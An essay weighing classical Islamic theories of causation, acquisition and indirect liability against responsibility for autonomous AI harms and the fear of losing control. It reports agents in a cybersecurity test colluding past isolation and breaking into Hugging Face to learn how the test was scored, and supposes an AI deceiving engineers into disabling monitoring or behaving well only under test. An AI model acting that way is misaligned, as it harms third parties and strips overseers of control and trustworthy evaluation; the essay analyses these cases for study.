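Can, who teaches theology at Siirt University in Turkey, worries about cases in which everyone has an excuse. One firm builds an autonomous system, another makes an armed drone and a third writes the algorithm that selects targets. If the drone kills a civilian, each firm can blame the others, and all of them can blame the algorithm.

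He answers that the scientists who create an AI system are responsible for its acts, including its autonomous ones. He thinks a Mu'tazili would treat the machine's acts as a continuation of human power, and that a Maturidi would trace them to human will and intention. He admits that neither school addresses AI directly and that he is assuming they would treat its acts like other indirect acts.

Can argues that developers who know that AI may be dangerous and carry on regardless cannot plead good intentions, because an intention is good only when the person has ruled out every bad outcome. By this standard almost nobody has good intentions. An anaesthetist, for example, knows that a few patients in every hundred thousand will die from the anaesthetic, but she still puts people to sleep in order to save their lives. It would be fairer to ask whether developers took precautions that matched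 the danger.

They might also plead that they did not know what the system would do. Here Can assumes, as he states in his abstract, that developers know the system's intentions, aims and knowledge comprehensively. But he also says that AI systems are too complex for people to always understand or control, and that holding people responsible for what they could not foresee would be a serious theological problem. He tries to reconcile these claims by pointing out that researchers have discussed the dangers of AI at length, so the scientists know about them.

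This confuses general knowledge with knowledge of particular events. A mechanic knows that brakes can fail, but he may not know that the brakes on a particular bus will fail next Tuesday. Developers likewise know a lot about how AI systems go wrong in general, but much less about what a given system will do on a given day. An Ash'ari could hardly credit them with knowing such particulars, since his school argued that people do not know even their own movements in detail.

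Can does not need such a strong assumption. If the mechanic sends out a bus without checking its brakes, he is to blame for the crash even though he could not have predicted it. Similarly, developers could be responsible for harms of a kind they had reason to expect and could have guarded against. They would not be responsible for every autonomous act, but a Mu'tazili could defend this narrower claim, because people can meet 'Abd al-Jabbar's condition of knowledge without being able to predict the future.

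He also has no good reason to hold only developers responsible. He approves of a European Parliament recommendation that lists manufacturers, operators, owners and users as the people who should bear liability. Someone who tells a harmless program to do something vicious has contributed more to the result than the program's designer.

### Can a programmer acquire a machine's output?

Hamid spreads responsibility more widely. In his formula, God creates the machine's act, the human acquires it and the machine mediates it. He names three kinds of human acquirer. The programmer bears full responsibility for harm that results from flaws he carelessly left in the system. The user is responsible for how he chooses to direct the machine, and the owner or operator for supervising it. Each acquires the act to the degree that he willed or intended it.

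The formula has the merit of excusing no one merely because someone else was involved, but it conflicts with the Ash'ari definition of acquisition, under which an acquired act must occur in the acquirer. Hamid accepts this definition when he explains the doctrine, calling the human being the locus of the act. A few pages later, he says that the locus of an artificial act is the technical system. If both statements are true, the programmer does not acquire the artificial act, because it does not occur in him.

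An Ash'ari cannot easily solve this by extending the locus to include machines. If a programmer in Baghdad could acquire what happens in a computer in Singapore, an archer could surely acquire the flight of an arrow he had held. Ash'aris would then, in effect, have accepted generated acts. Timing is also a problem, because a created power lasts only an instant and the programmer may be asleep when the machine acts.

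A better Ash'ari account starts from what the human does acquire. Suppose an engineer types a command that starts an AI agent:

1. God creates in her the intention to start the agent, the power to type and the movements of her fingers. She acquires these.
2. God creates the later events in the computers, following his custom. She does not acquire these.
3. God's law tells her which acts of this kind are forbidden, and what she owes if harm follows from them.

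On this account, a person who deploys an agent answers for deploying it. She is liable for the damage that follows because the law makes her so, not because she had any power over it. This suits the Ash'ari school, which bases good and bad on God's command. Hamid comes close to this account when he says that programming only prepares a cause, and that God creates the effect when the cause occurs.

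Muslim jurists reasoned about real archers in a similar way. In his manual *al-Hidaya*, the Hanafi jurist al-Marghinani (d. 1197) discusses a man who shoots an arrow at a Muslim. While the arrow is in the air, the victim renounces Islam, which in classical law meant that nobody owed blood money for killing him. Abu Hanifa held that the archer still owes it. Al-Marghinani explains that liability arises from the archer's act of shooting, and that the archer does nothing after that. Abu Hanifa's two leading students disagreed, because the law no longer protected the victim when the arrow struck. Abu Hanifa's opinion is the one an Ash'ari needs, although most Hanafis were Maturidis in theology.

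The account makes liability depend partly on luck. If two engineers start identical agents with the same carelessness, and one agent shuts down a hospital's computers while the other does no damage, the engineers have acquired acts of the same kind. But only the first agent's engineer will owe the hospital money. A Mu'tazili can say that she did more because she generated the damage, whereas an Ash'ari has to say that God created more after her act than after her colleague's.

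An Ash'ari can accept this if he distinguishes guilt from compensation. According to a well-known saying of the Prophet, when two Muslims fight with swords, both the killer and the man he kills go to hell, because the dead man was also eager to kill his opponent. God may likewise judge the two engineers equally, but only one hospital needs its computers repaired, and somebody has to pay for that.

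### What Islamic law says about indirect harm

Muslim jurists distinguish doing harm directly (*mubashara*) from causing it indirectly (*tasabbub*). The Mecelle, an Ottoman civil code of 1869 to 1876 based on Hanafi law, explains the difference with a hanging lamp. A man who cuts the cord destroys the cord directly and the lamp indirectly, because the lamp breaks when it hits the floor. The code treats the two kinds of harm differently:

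- Someone who does damage directly must pay for it even if he didn't mean to do it.
- Someone who causes damage indirectly must pay only if he was at fault. A man who digs a well in a public road without permission owes the price of an animal that falls in, but a man who digs one on his own land owes nothing.
- If one man digs the well and another throws the animal into it, the second man pays.

The Mu'tazila also used the word *mubashara*, for acts a person performs directly rather than generates, but the jurists applied it differently. They treated shooting a man with an arrow as direct killing, although the arrow's flight was the theologians' standard example of a generated act.

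Ash'ari jurists could use these rules without giving up their theology. In *al-Mustasfa*, his handbook of legal theory, al-Ghazali explains that a cause in the original sense is something *at* which a result occurs, not something *by* which it occurs. If one man digs a well and another pushes a victim into it, the death happens by the push and at the well. Al-Razi used the same two prepositions for natural causes. When al-Ghazali says that the death happens by the push, he is speaking as a lawyer, since in his theology God creates the death.

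A person can also be liable for damage without being under obligation. A small child who breaks a neighbour's jar owes its price out of his own property, although God will not judge him for breaking it. In classical law, a killer's male relatives pay the blood money for an accidental killing, even if they were nowhere near. The law makes them liable although they neither acquired nor generated the killing.

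The rules about animals are the closest thing in Islamic law to a law of autonomous machines. They are based on a saying of the Prophet that there is no liability for injuries animals cause. In the Mecelle, an owner therefore owes nothing for what his animal does of its own accord. But he must pay if he sees it doing damage and fails to stop it, or if his neighbours have warned him to secure a bull that gores or a dog that bites and he has not done so.

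Jurists disagreed about whether a man who opens someone else's birdcage must pay for the bird if it escapes. Abu Hanifa held that he owes nothing, because the bird flew away by its own choice. His student al-Shaybani held that he must pay, because birds naturally fly away and the law takes no account of their choices. Many Shafi'is held that he must pay if the bird flew off at once, but not if it sat in the open cage for a while first.

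This dispute matters for AI because a bird is under no obligation and cannot sin, yet for Abu Hanifa its choice may still break the link between a man's act and the harm that follows. An AI agent that chooses its own steps might break the link in the same way, which would benefit its developers. Al-Shaybani's view is more sensible for machines. If a system normally takes any opening it finds, whoever leaves one should expect the system to take it.

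An article from Diyanet, Turkey's directorate of religious affairs, argues that we must clarify whether intelligent systems are subjects or objects before we can settle their legal status, and that kalam should help with this. That is true if someone wants to give machines rights or duties of their own. It is less clearly true of compensation, since the owner of a bull that gores someone has to pay whether or not theologians consider the bull a subject.

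### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

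The table applies each view to the break-in, on the assumption that the agents had no will or knowledge of their own.

| View | What produces the break-in | What people at the company answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Bishr and most Mu'tazilis | The people who set the agents going | The break-in, as a generated act |
| Al-Nazzam | God, through the nature of the machines | Setting the agents going |
| Mu'ammar | The machines, by their nature | Setting the agents going |
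| Thumama | Nothing | Setting the agents going |
| Ash'aris | God | The acts they acquired, with whatever liability the law attaches |
| Maturidis | God | Their choices, and the results they intended |
| Can | The developers, as an extension of their power | Everything the agents did |
| Hamid | God, with humans as acquirers | The agents' acts, according to each person's role |

The Mu'tazili reason for Bishr's answer, which looks the simplest, applies only in part. A stone goes where the thrower aims it, whereas nobody at OpenAI aimed the agents at Hugging Face. Although the break-in would not have happened without the company's test, its staff did not direct it. The example of the ring shows that a man can be the author of something he did not intend, but not that he is to blame for it. To blame the staff, a Mu'tazili would also have to ask what they knew or could have found out, which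 is close to what California's claim of foreseeability is about.

A Mu'tazili would also have to decide whether a machine can be an agent before he could say whose act the break-in was. If the machines had a motive in 'Abd al-Jabbar's sense, such as a belief that the attack would benefit them, and the power and will to go with it, the break-in was their own act and no human generated it. If "motive" is only a convenient word for a pattern in their behaviour, the humans may have generated it.

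An Ash'ari can judge the people involved without deciding whether the agents had minds. In his view, these people did not acquire the break-in in either case. They acquired the acts of building the agents, designing the test and starting it, and he can ask whether they did these things with proper care. The doctrine gives people less power over events, but in this case it makes it easier to say what they are responsible for.

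The Maturidi rule, as Can states it, covers someone who intends a result and sets up its causes. OpenAI intended to run a test, and no one has shown that it intended a break-in. The rule would therefore not make the company's staff responsible for the attack itself, and Can would have to rely on his argument that developers know the dangers. That argument is stronger here than usual, because people who test how well AI agents can break into computers have an obvious reason to consider that the agents might break into the wrong ones.

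Hamid's three roles do little to divide the blame, because one company made the agents, used them and ran the test. He says the principle of acquisition can also make an institution responsible if it has power and choice. But created power exists in a living body, and a company has neither a body nor a heart in which God could create an intention. Strictly speaking, only the people who work there can acquire an act. The company's liability would have to be like that of relatives who pay blood money, which the law assigns without supposing that they acted.

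A jurist who applied the rules on indirect harm would probably treat the company as an indirect cause and ask whether it was at fault. Because the agents got out, they are better compared to a bull than to a well that a man digs on his own land, which he is free to do and which resembles a closed test. If the company had good reason to expect its agents to escape and attack someone, it was like a bull's owner whose neighbours had warned him, and it owes compensation even though it wished Hugging Face no harm. If nobody could have expected it, the company was more like the owner of a quiet cow that one day jumps a fence. The agents' choices would not excuse the company in the first case, because a bull that gores also acts of its own accord.

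Unlike an arrow in flight, a running computer program can often be stopped. If anyone at the company knew what the agents were doing and could have shut them down, leaving them running was a further act to answer for. An Ash'ari can say this as readily as a Mu'tazili, because he holds that rest is an accident, just as motion is. A man who deliberately keeps his hand away from the switch has therefore acquired the hand's stillness.

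## Whether occasionalism weakens or recasts the fear of losing control

Someone who believes that God creates every movement might wonder why anyone should reach for the switch. If God has decreed that an AI system will do damage, it will do it, and if he has not, it won't. The full argument goes like this:

1. Only God has power.
2. So no machine can seize power.
3. Whatever God has decreed will happen, whatever people do.
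4. So precautions against AI make no difference.
5. So people have no reason to fear losing control of AI or to guard against it.

An Ash'ari accepts step 1, and step 2 follows if "power" means the power to bring things into existence. But on the Ash'ari view the Mongols also lacked that power, and they still sacked Baghdad in 1258. People who fear losing control of AI are worried about something more like that than about AI becoming a second creator.

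The mistake in step 3 lies in the words "whatever people do". Ash'aris hold that God decrees what people do as well as what follows. If God has decreed that a patient will take a medicine and recover, it doesn't follow that the patient would have recovered without it. Greek philosophers called the kind of reasoning in step 3 the "idle argument", and the Stoic Chrysippus answered that fate may include calling the doctor as well as getting better. Al-Ghazali says much the same about prayer in the *Revival*. Accepting God's decree does not require a soldier to leave his shield at home, or a farmer to leave his seed unwatered on the grounds that it will sprout anyway if God has decreed it.

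Belief in the decree also gives no assurance that things will turn out well. The Qur'an describes whole peoples whom God destroyed, such as 'Ad and Thamud. A believer might reply that scripture foretells events that must come before the end of the world, so AI cannot wipe out humanity before then. Even if that is right, a disaster could kill a great many people without contradicting any prophecy.

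### Tying the camel

The best-known answer to this argument is a saying of the Prophet that al-Ghazali quotes in his book on *tawakkul*, or reliance on God for outcomes. The Prophet asked a desert Arab why he had let his camel loose, and the man said he was relying on God. The Prophet told him, "Tie it and depend on God."

Al-Ghazali compares reliance on God to a client's trust in a lawyer, which rests on the lawyer being perceptive, capable, eloquent and kind. If the client knows that the lawyer's custom is to argue only from written records, al-Ghazali adds, then trusting him fully includes bringing the record to court. A client who leaves it at home out of complete faith in him has misunderstood how the lawyer works. A believer likewise knows that, by God's custom, tied camels usually stay and loose ones wander, so tying the camel is part of trusting God. *Causality and its Ethical Status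 in al-Ghazali's Epistemological System* (Rayan, 2018) accordingly treats al-Ghazali's view of causality together with his views on reliance and work.

On the Ash'ari view, the rope does not hold the camel. The camel merely stays where it is after being tied. An opponent could object that a storm also regularly follows a falling barometer, but nobody tries to prevent storms by pushing the needle back up. An Ash'ari can answer that experience distinguishes the two cases. The storm comes even when people push the needle up, but camels are usually still there in the morning when people choose to tie them. God's custom includes what follows when people intervene, so people can learn which interventions are worth making.

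### Turning back from the plague

The caliph 'Umar faced the argument from decree in the late 630s, when he was travelling to Syria. According to *Sahih al-Bukhari 5729*, a report in the most respected Sunni collection of the Prophet's sayings, his commanders met him on the way with news of an epidemic. He consulted the early emigrants from Mecca and then the Muslims of Medina, and each group was divided over whether he should go on. He then asked the older men of the Prophet's tribe, who all advised him to turn back, and he announced that he would start back in the morning.

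Abu 'Ubayda, one of the commanders, asked 'Umar whether he was running away from what God had ordained. 'Umar said that they were "running from what Allah had ordained to what Allah has ordained". He asked Abu 'Ubayda to imagine taking his camels into a valley with one green side and one dry side. God would have ordained their grazing whichever side they grazed on.

'Umar's point is that nobody can use God's decree to choose a side, because nobody knows it beforehand, whereas anyone can see where the grass is. He also decided while his advisers were still divided and before he had heard any ruling on the matter. Another companion, 'Abd al-Rahman ibn 'Awf, later reported the Prophet's instruction that people should not enter a land where there is plague, or flee from one where they already are.

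Al-Ghazali explains the second half of this instruction on the grounds that if the healthy left, nobody would nurse the sick. Abu 'Ubayda went back to his troops and died in the epidemic. By similar reasoning, a company that discovered a danger in a system it had already released could not simply abandon the people who depended on it.

### Which precautions count

Al-Ghazali thought people could make two opposite mistakes about means (*asbab*), the ordinary steps that results regularly follow. In his view, crediting means with power gives God a partner, while ignoring them disrespects the religious law and misuses reason. He calls it a fool's idea that relying on God requires lying on the ground like a discarded plank.

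He grades means as certain, probable or fanciful, according to how regularly the result follows.

| Grade | Al-Ghazali's examples | What he says about them |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Eating when hungry, sowing before a harvest | Giving them up is madness, not reliance |
| Probable | Taking food into the desert, most medical treatment | Using them is compatible with reliance, and some people may do without them |
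| Fanciful | Charms and spells | Reliance requires giving them up |

Two of his stories concern people who tried to do without means. A hermit went into the mountains and vowed to ask nobody for food until God provided it. After seven days he was close to death, and God told him he would get nothing until he went back to live among people. In the other, Moses fell ill and refused a well-known remedy, saying God would cure him without it. God refused to cure him until he took it, and asked who else had put the benefit into medicine.

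This grading suits AI safeguards rather well. A cut-off switch that has worked in thousands of trials is close to a certain means, and a monitoring program that catches most misbehaviour is a probable one. A safeguard that nobody has tested is more like a charm, because people trust it without having seen that anything follows from it. (Al-Ghazali also had religious objections to charms, which do not apply to software.)

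Al-Ghazali also forbids people to sleep among wild beasts, in the path of a torrent or beside a wall that is about to fall. If, under God's custom, an AI system regularly does harm when people leave it unguarded, it belongs on this list, and people should guard against it as they do against fire.

Although his book makes a case for caution, he also admires saints who crossed deserts without food and gives six reasons why a pious person might refuse medicine. One early ascetic refused treatment for smallpox because 'Ad and Thamud had physicians too, who died along with their patients. A reader who wanted religious support for taking risks with AI could find some in these passages.

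But these saints risked only their own lives. Al-Ghazali allows a man to go hungry as an exercise in reliance on God but forbids him to impose hunger on his family. He also tells how Abu Bakr, later the first caliph, blocked the snake holes in the cave where he and the Prophet were hiding, and stresses that Abu Bakr did this for the Prophet's sake, not his own. Someone who releases a dangerous AI system puts other people at risk, so the saints' example does not excuse him.

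Al-Ghazali also recommends patience with injuries from other people, but says that putting up with snakes and wild animals is not part of reliance on God. A machine without a will would fall into the same category as the animals, so putting up with harm from it would not be part of reliance either.

### What people lose when they lose control

Occasionalism changes the account of what control is. On this view, when a driver brakes, God creates her intention, the movement of her foot and the slowing of the car. She has no power that acts on the wheels. Her control consists only in the car regularly slowing down when she means it to, and she loses that control if the brakes fail.

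A person controls an outcome only if it would be different if they willed something different. A man who wants the sun to rise every morning always gets what he wants, but he does not control the sun, because it would rise even if he wanted it not to. 'Abd al-Jabbar argued from this kind of dependence that people produce their own acts, but an Ash'ari can accept the dependence and attribute it to God's custom.

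People therefore control an AI system if it regularly changes course when they redirect it, keeps to their corrections, and stops when they tell it to. An engineer can test all of this without a theory of causation, and an Ash'ari and an atheist could agree on the tests.

An atheist and an Ash'ari would disagree about what was at stake. The atheist may think humanity has a power of its own that a machine could take away. For the Ash'ari, people have always depended on a match between what they will and what happens, which they did not make and cannot guarantee. Someone learns this when, after a stroke, his arm no longer moves when he wants it to. This may make an Ash'ari humbler about human control, but it gives him no reason to care less about keeping it, since losing it could still harm him.

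Defining control as a match between what people will and what happens is inadequate, because an AI system could preserve the match by changing what people want. Suppose a system falsely persuades its engineers that it no longer needs monitoring, and they turn the monitoring off. What they will still matches what happens, but they have lost control in any sense worth caring about. An Ash'ari cannot say that their decision isn't really theirs, because he thinks every human will comes from outside the person. But he can say that they decided without knowing what they were doing. The match that matters is therefore between what happens and what people would will if they knew the relevant facts.

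### Crediting a machine with power of its own

Abdelnour considers whether reverence for AI could become *shirk*, the sin of giving God partners. He thinks using intelligent tools, even autonomous ones, is not *shirk*. The danger begins when people treat a system's output as absolute moral guidance or as a verdict on their fate, for example in a legal ruling or the choice of a husband. He compares this to what al-Ghazali called "hidden *shirk*", relying on something other than God in matters of ultimate concern.

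Hamid wants to prohibit deifying technology or believing it is independent. His main target is transhumanism, the movement that hopes to overcome human limitations through technology. He cites al-Jurjani for the principle that everything except God needs God to exist, so nothing else can act independently.

For a strict Ash'ari, believing that an AI system acts by its own power is the same error as believing that fire burns by its own power. It is also a mistake about ordinary facts, since AI systems run on chips that people made and stop when the electricity fails. People who fear AI can make the theological error as easily as people who revere it, because anyone who thinks a superintelligent machine could do anything has attributed God's omnipotence to it.

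Abdelnour says that fears of a "god-like" AI come from misunderstanding both technology and theology. That is a fair point about gods, but a thing can be dangerous without being like a god. In al-Ghazali's view, a person who relies on God fears the one who controls snakes rather than the snake itself, which cannot bite without God's help. Abu Bakr presumably believed this too, yet he still blocked the holes against snakes, so the belief is compatible with taking precautions.

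### Does a new kind of system have a custom?

On the Ash'ari view, a long record of good behaviour never makes further good behaviour necessary. This is equally true of bridges bearing weight and bread nourishing people, so it alone is no reason to distrust AI. A new AI system is harder to trust because confidence in a custom comes from repeated experience, and people have very little experience of the system. They have used fire since prehistory in all kinds of conditions, while a new model may have a record of a few weeks, mostly from tests.

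Its makers could appeal to the record of earlier models, but only if the new model is the same kind of thing. A philosopher would say that two samples of scammony share a nature, but an Ash'ari believes that all atoms are alike, so he has to judge by observed resemblance. Avicenna was cautious too, and thought that experience of scammony supports conclusions only about conditions like those people have observed, because something in another country might stop it from purging. New AI models usually differ from old ones in what they can do, the difference that matters most for safety. A man who has raised a lion cub may have months of evidence that it is gentle, but this tells him little about the grown lion. Unlike the makers of a new model, he can ask people who have met grown lions.

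Testing reduces the problem but does not remove it. A system might behave well in every test because it had nothing to gain by behaving badly. Its testers might attribute this to good character until the circumstances changed, much as al-Ghazali's man who was cured of blindness thought his eyes alone let him see, until the sun set and he learned that he also needed light.

Mathematical proof can give firmer assurance, since al-Ghazali held that even God cannot make a contradiction true. If someone proves that a program, run exactly as written, never sends a certain command, nothing can make that result false. But only custom, though well established, assures anyone that the chips will run the program as written. The harder problem is finding a proof that covers everything people care about, such as whether the program will ever deceive them.

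A new system has no established custom of causing disasters either, and someone might conclude that there is nothing yet to fear. Al-Ghazali tells a story about this attitude, in which a man warns another that a lion is behind him and that he can see it by turning round. The other replies that he will not turn round until he knows the warning is true, and that he cannot know this until he turns round. Al-Ghazali thinks this reply is stupid and harms only the man who gives it.

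He was defending the duty to listen to prophets, who have a stronger claim to be believed than AI forecasters do. Turning round also takes little effort, whereas halting AI development would mean giving up a great deal. The story therefore supports examining a system carefully before releasing it more than it supports never building one.

### Algorithmic prediction as "false qadar"

People can also be fatalistic about machines. Amin and colleagues are concerned with predictive algorithms that decide what people see online, who gets a loan or where the police patrol. They call such prediction "false *qadar*", *qadar* being God's decree, because it looks like destiny but comes from records of what people have already done. The process reinforces itself:

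1. The system uses a man's past clicks to predict what he will want.
2. It shows him more of that and less of everything else.
3. He clicks on what he sees.
4. His clicks seem to confirm the prediction, and his choices narrow further.

A hiring system that learns from decades in which men got most of the posts will tend to go on choosing men. A woman it rejects without explanation may accept the decision as a believer accepts God's decree. Amin and colleagues argue that she should not. God's reasons are hidden because he transcends human understanding, whereas a company's system is obscure because it is complicated, the company keeps it secret, or its data are bad. They reject "passive acquiescence" to such systems but do not want people to give up technology.

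This is the best part of their argument, and it supports 'Umar's answer to Abu 'Ubayda. Nobody knows God's decree in advance, so a computer's forecast cannot be a report of it. If a program predicts that a released prisoner will reoffend, he is as free not to as he was before the prediction.

Other parts of the article are less convincing. It says that algorithmic knowledge only describes events and never causes them, but also that algorithms manipulate and coerce people. A strict Ash'ari could avoid this inconsistency by saying that no algorithm causes anything, but that God's custom is to create certain choices after certain kinds of advertisement. The article also describes algorithms as trapped in the past and unable to accommodate anything truly new, which fits a video feed better than a system that finds new proofs.

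Amin and colleagues' account of acquisition also changes. They first give the strict version, but later call the human will "a real secondary cause", which strict Ash'aris deny. The later version is closer to al-Juwayni's final view, or to Frank's reading of al-Ash'ari.

The difference matters because the article contrasts acquisition, which it says empowers people to choose, with algorithms, which bypass their reason. On the strict view, acquisition gives a person's will no effect on what happens. A man who clicks on a lurid headline after software has predicted what will tempt him acquires that click just as he would acquire the act of opening a law book. An Ash'ari can still blame the people who designed the temptation, because they acquired the act of designing it.

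### Hamid's rule of human supervision

Hamid concludes from his account of acquisition that a human will should be present in every AI action that affects people's lives, and that nobody may rely entirely on AI for decisions about worship, rights or human life. He also wants institutions to set up bodies of religious and technical experts to review what their systems do.

His main reason is that total reliance on a machine removes the knowledge and intention that obligation requires. Keeping a human involved would ensure that someone can be held responsible, but it would not ensure control. A clerk who approves five hundred AI decisions an hour supplies an intention for each, but if he has no time to read them, the system's recommendations will determine the outcomes.

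Hamid also argues that fully autonomous systems need supervision because they perceive too little to understand moral standards. This reason will weaken if the systems improve. His rule is also too broad, since a pacemaker automatically determines when to stimulate a patient's heart, and the patient relies on it completely. Most people accept this because pacemakers have a long track record and do only one thing.

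Al-Ghazali's grading offers a better basis for the rule. Supervision is a means, and it deserves as much trust as its results justify. If supervisors regularly notice a system's mistakes and can stop it in time, their supervision is at least a probable means. If they cannot follow what the system is doing, their supervision is closer to the means he grades lowest, such as charms.

### How the Mu'tazila would frame the danger

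A Mu'tazili can reject the argument from decree at step 1, because he thinks people have real power over what they do. If people let a dangerous system loose when they could have prevented it, they are at fault and none of the blame falls on God.

The Mu'tazila thought that reason alone obliges people to protect themselves from harm, including harm that is only probable. Their five principles included a duty to command right and forbid wrong, which can require people to restrain others. Together, these two duties give a Mu'tazili a direct argument for preventing an AI disaster. An Ash'ari reaches a similar conclusion from God's command and custom.

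For a Mu'tazili, losing control means losing a power that people really had, as when a system stops responding to an engineer's commands. An Ash'ari would say that the engineer never had power over the system, because her power never extended beyond her own body.

A Mu'tazili has no more reason than an Ash'ari to count on God to prevent an AI disaster. Some Mu'tazila held that God must do what is best for people, which might lead a believer to expect him to step in. But the school also taught that God lets people misuse the power he has given them, and that he makes sure their victims are compensated in the next life.

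Sunnis and Mu'tazilis had different versions of a story about 'Umar and a thief who pleaded that he had stolen by God's decree. In the version that many Sunnis tell, 'Umar answers that he will cut off the man's hand by God's decree too. In the Mu'tazili version, he has the hand cut off for the theft and then has the man flogged for lying about God. A company that blamed God's decree for what its AI had done would lose its case under either version, and under the Mu'tazili version it would also be punished for the excuse.

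## Whether belief in divine decree makes people less careful

The theologians had good answers to the argument from decree, but a believer who has never heard of 'Umar's valley might still ignore a danger because he thinks God has settled the outcome. Researchers have looked for this effect among drivers, students in earthquake zones and people deciding whether to get vaccinated, with mixed results. In the study that best separates belief in predestination from a feeling of helplessness, helplessness mattered much more.

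### How many Muslims believe in fate

Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2012) draws on more than 38,000 face-to-face interviews with Muslims in 39 countries and territories. Interviewers asked about predestination, or fate, in 23 countries, and in 19 of those at least seven in ten Muslims said they believed in it. The table shows some of the results along with the largest Muslim tradition in each country.

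| Country | Muslims who believe in fate | Largest tradition |
|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 98% | Maliki, usually Ash'ari |
| Indonesia | 95% | Shafi'i, usually Ash'ari |
| Morocco | 91% | Maliki, usually Ash'ari |
| Afghanistan | 95% | Hanafi, usually Maturidi |
| Turkey | 92% | Hanafi, usually Maturidi |
| Bangladesh | 74% | Hanafi, usually Maturidi |
| Kazakhstan | 59% | Hanafi, usually Maturidi |
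| Albania | 44% | Hanafi, usually Maturidi |
| Azerbaijan | 93% | Twelver Shi'i |

Belief in fate is common in the Ash'ari countries, but it is just as common in Afghanistan and Azerbaijan. The official Twelver position is that God does not create human acts, so a person who professes belief in fate need not hold anything like the Ash'ari doctrine. Pew Research Center describes the traditional belief as predestination combined with free will. An Ash'ari, a Maturidi and someone who thinks all effort is pointless could each say they believe in fate and mean different things.

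Pew found a link between frequent prayer and belief in fate in only seven of the 23 countries. In Kosovo, for example, 59% of Muslims who pray several times a day believe in fate, compared with 36% of those who pray less often.

Almost all Tunisian Muslims believe in fate, so this belief also cannot explain why some of them wear seat belts and others do not. Comparing countries doesn't help much either, because they differ in wealth, policing and building standards as well as in belief.

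People without any Islamic doctrine of decree neglect precautions too. Risk Management Magazine's *Cultural Barriers to Earthquake Preparedness* (2012) describes research in Japan, the United States and Turkey. The people interviewed generally knew the danger of earthquakes and how to prepare for them, and the Japanese ranked earthquakes as their greatest personal threat. Yet few people in any of the three countries had prepared. The researchers blamed fatalism, anxiety and distrust of the authorities.

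### Road crashes in Pakistan

Pakistan's official statistics recorded 5,280 road deaths in 2009–2010, while the World Health Organization estimated 41,494 a year. Part of the gap may come from different ways of counting. *Under-reporting of road crashes in Pakistan and the role of fate* (Kayani, Fleiter and King, 2013) argues that fatalism also contributes, because people who think God caused a crash see no reason to report it.

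The evidence comes from 30 long interviews with drivers, police officers, policy makers and religious orators in Lahore, Islamabad and Rawalpindi. One police officer said he had never tried to find out who was at fault in the accidents he saw: "I have left it on God". Others described families who had pardoned a driver for killing a relative, on the grounds that the death was fated. Pakistani law allows such pardons.

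Some of this has explanations other than fatalism. A taxi driver said a van came out of a side lane and wrecked his bumper. After a heated argument, he forgave the van driver, who was poor, "for the sake of God". He clearly thought the van driver was to blame, or there would have been nothing to forgive. People also had practical reasons to avoid the police, since the procedures are long and some officers ask for bribes.

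Kayani and colleagues coined the term "fabricated fatalism" for cases where a driver blames fate to hide his own mistake. Few of their interviewees mentioned it, but it shows why talk of fate after a crash is poor evidence of the cause. Similarly, the thief who pleaded God's decree before 'Umar had presumably stolen because he wanted the goods, not because he believed in the decree.

A conference paper from the same project, *The role of cultural beliefs in contributing to risky road use behaviour*, goes further and reports that people used fatalism to justify dangerous driving and resist safety advice. It also reports that these beliefs reflect popular Islam rather than scholars' views, and that educated people and officials held them too. But the researchers did not watch anyone drive or compare fatalistic drivers with others. A man who speeds because he is late may mention fate only when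 an interviewer asks him about it.

The finding about crash reports is more worrying than the one about driving, because if the police never establish why a crash happened, nobody learns how to prevent the next one. Fatalism after an accident can therefore make later accidents more likely, even if it did not help cause the first.

Fatalism also need not be religious. *Fatalism and road safety in developing countries, with a focus on Pakistan* (2011) distinguishes theological from empirical fatalism and says that both also exist in developed countries. A driver who has seen careful friends die on a bad road might conclude from experience alone that care is useless.

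### Earthquakes in Lebanon and Turkey

Baytiyeh and Naja (2016), in *The effects of fatalism and denial on earthquake preparedness levels*, surveyed 901 students at two universities in Lebanon. The students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Their average rating for having prepared, such as by storing food and water or making a family plan, was 2.2. More fatalistic students tended to have prepared less, with a correlation of −0.42 (0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse relation).

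This is a fairly strong link, but the questionnaire partly guarantees it. One of its four fatalistic statements was that earthquakes are "something that we cannot prepare for". People who agree with that are unlikely to prepare, whatever they believe about God. The other three were that an earthquake is an act of God, that God will protect the righteous during one, and that earthquakes are sometimes a punishment for sin. Of these three, Ash'ari doctrine about causes commits a student only to the belief that an earthquake is an act of God, and a student who believes that can still store water.

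The published figures are also inconsistent. According to the article, fatalism, denial and awareness of the danger explain 57% of the variation in how prepared students were, but its analysis of variance implies 33%, and its correlations and regression weights imply about 17%. The study also did not adjust for income or trust in the government, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Demirbilek and Uzman (2023), in *Fatalistic Tendency as a Predict of Disaster Preparedness Beliefs in University Students*, used a better questionnaire, with separate questions about predetermination, personal control, luck and superstition. It can therefore distinguish a student who thinks events are predetermined from one who thinks her choices make no difference. They gave it to 212 students at a vocational school in northern Turkey in January 2022, along with questions about preparing for disasters, such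 as whether they thought a disaster would affect them and whether they felt able to prepare for one.

| Belief | Correlation with belief in preparing |
|---|---|
| Weak personal control | −0.30 |
| Superstition | −0.22 |
| Luck | −0.16 |
| Predetermination | −0.05 (no significant relation) |

Belief in predetermination was also almost unrelated to a weak sense of control (−0.08). These students seem to have kept the two ideas apart, as an Ash'ari would expect, since his answer to the argument from decree depends on that distinction.

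The study found that students who believed more strongly in predetermination also saw more obstacles to preparing, even after the researchers allowed for superstition and luck. The sample was small, four-fifths of the students were women, and their school offers a course in disaster management. The study also measured students' beliefs about preparing, not whether they had prepared.

Türk, Ulusoy Doğmuş and Batmaz (2025), in *Religious Fatalism and Earthquake Preparedness among Turkish Muslims*, surveyed 246 Muslim students who had lived through an earthquake. They collected their data after the February 2023 earthquakes, which killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey. More fatalistic students felt slightly less prepared (−0.17). The study measured psychological preparedness, such as being able to manage one's fear, and not whether students had emergency supplies.

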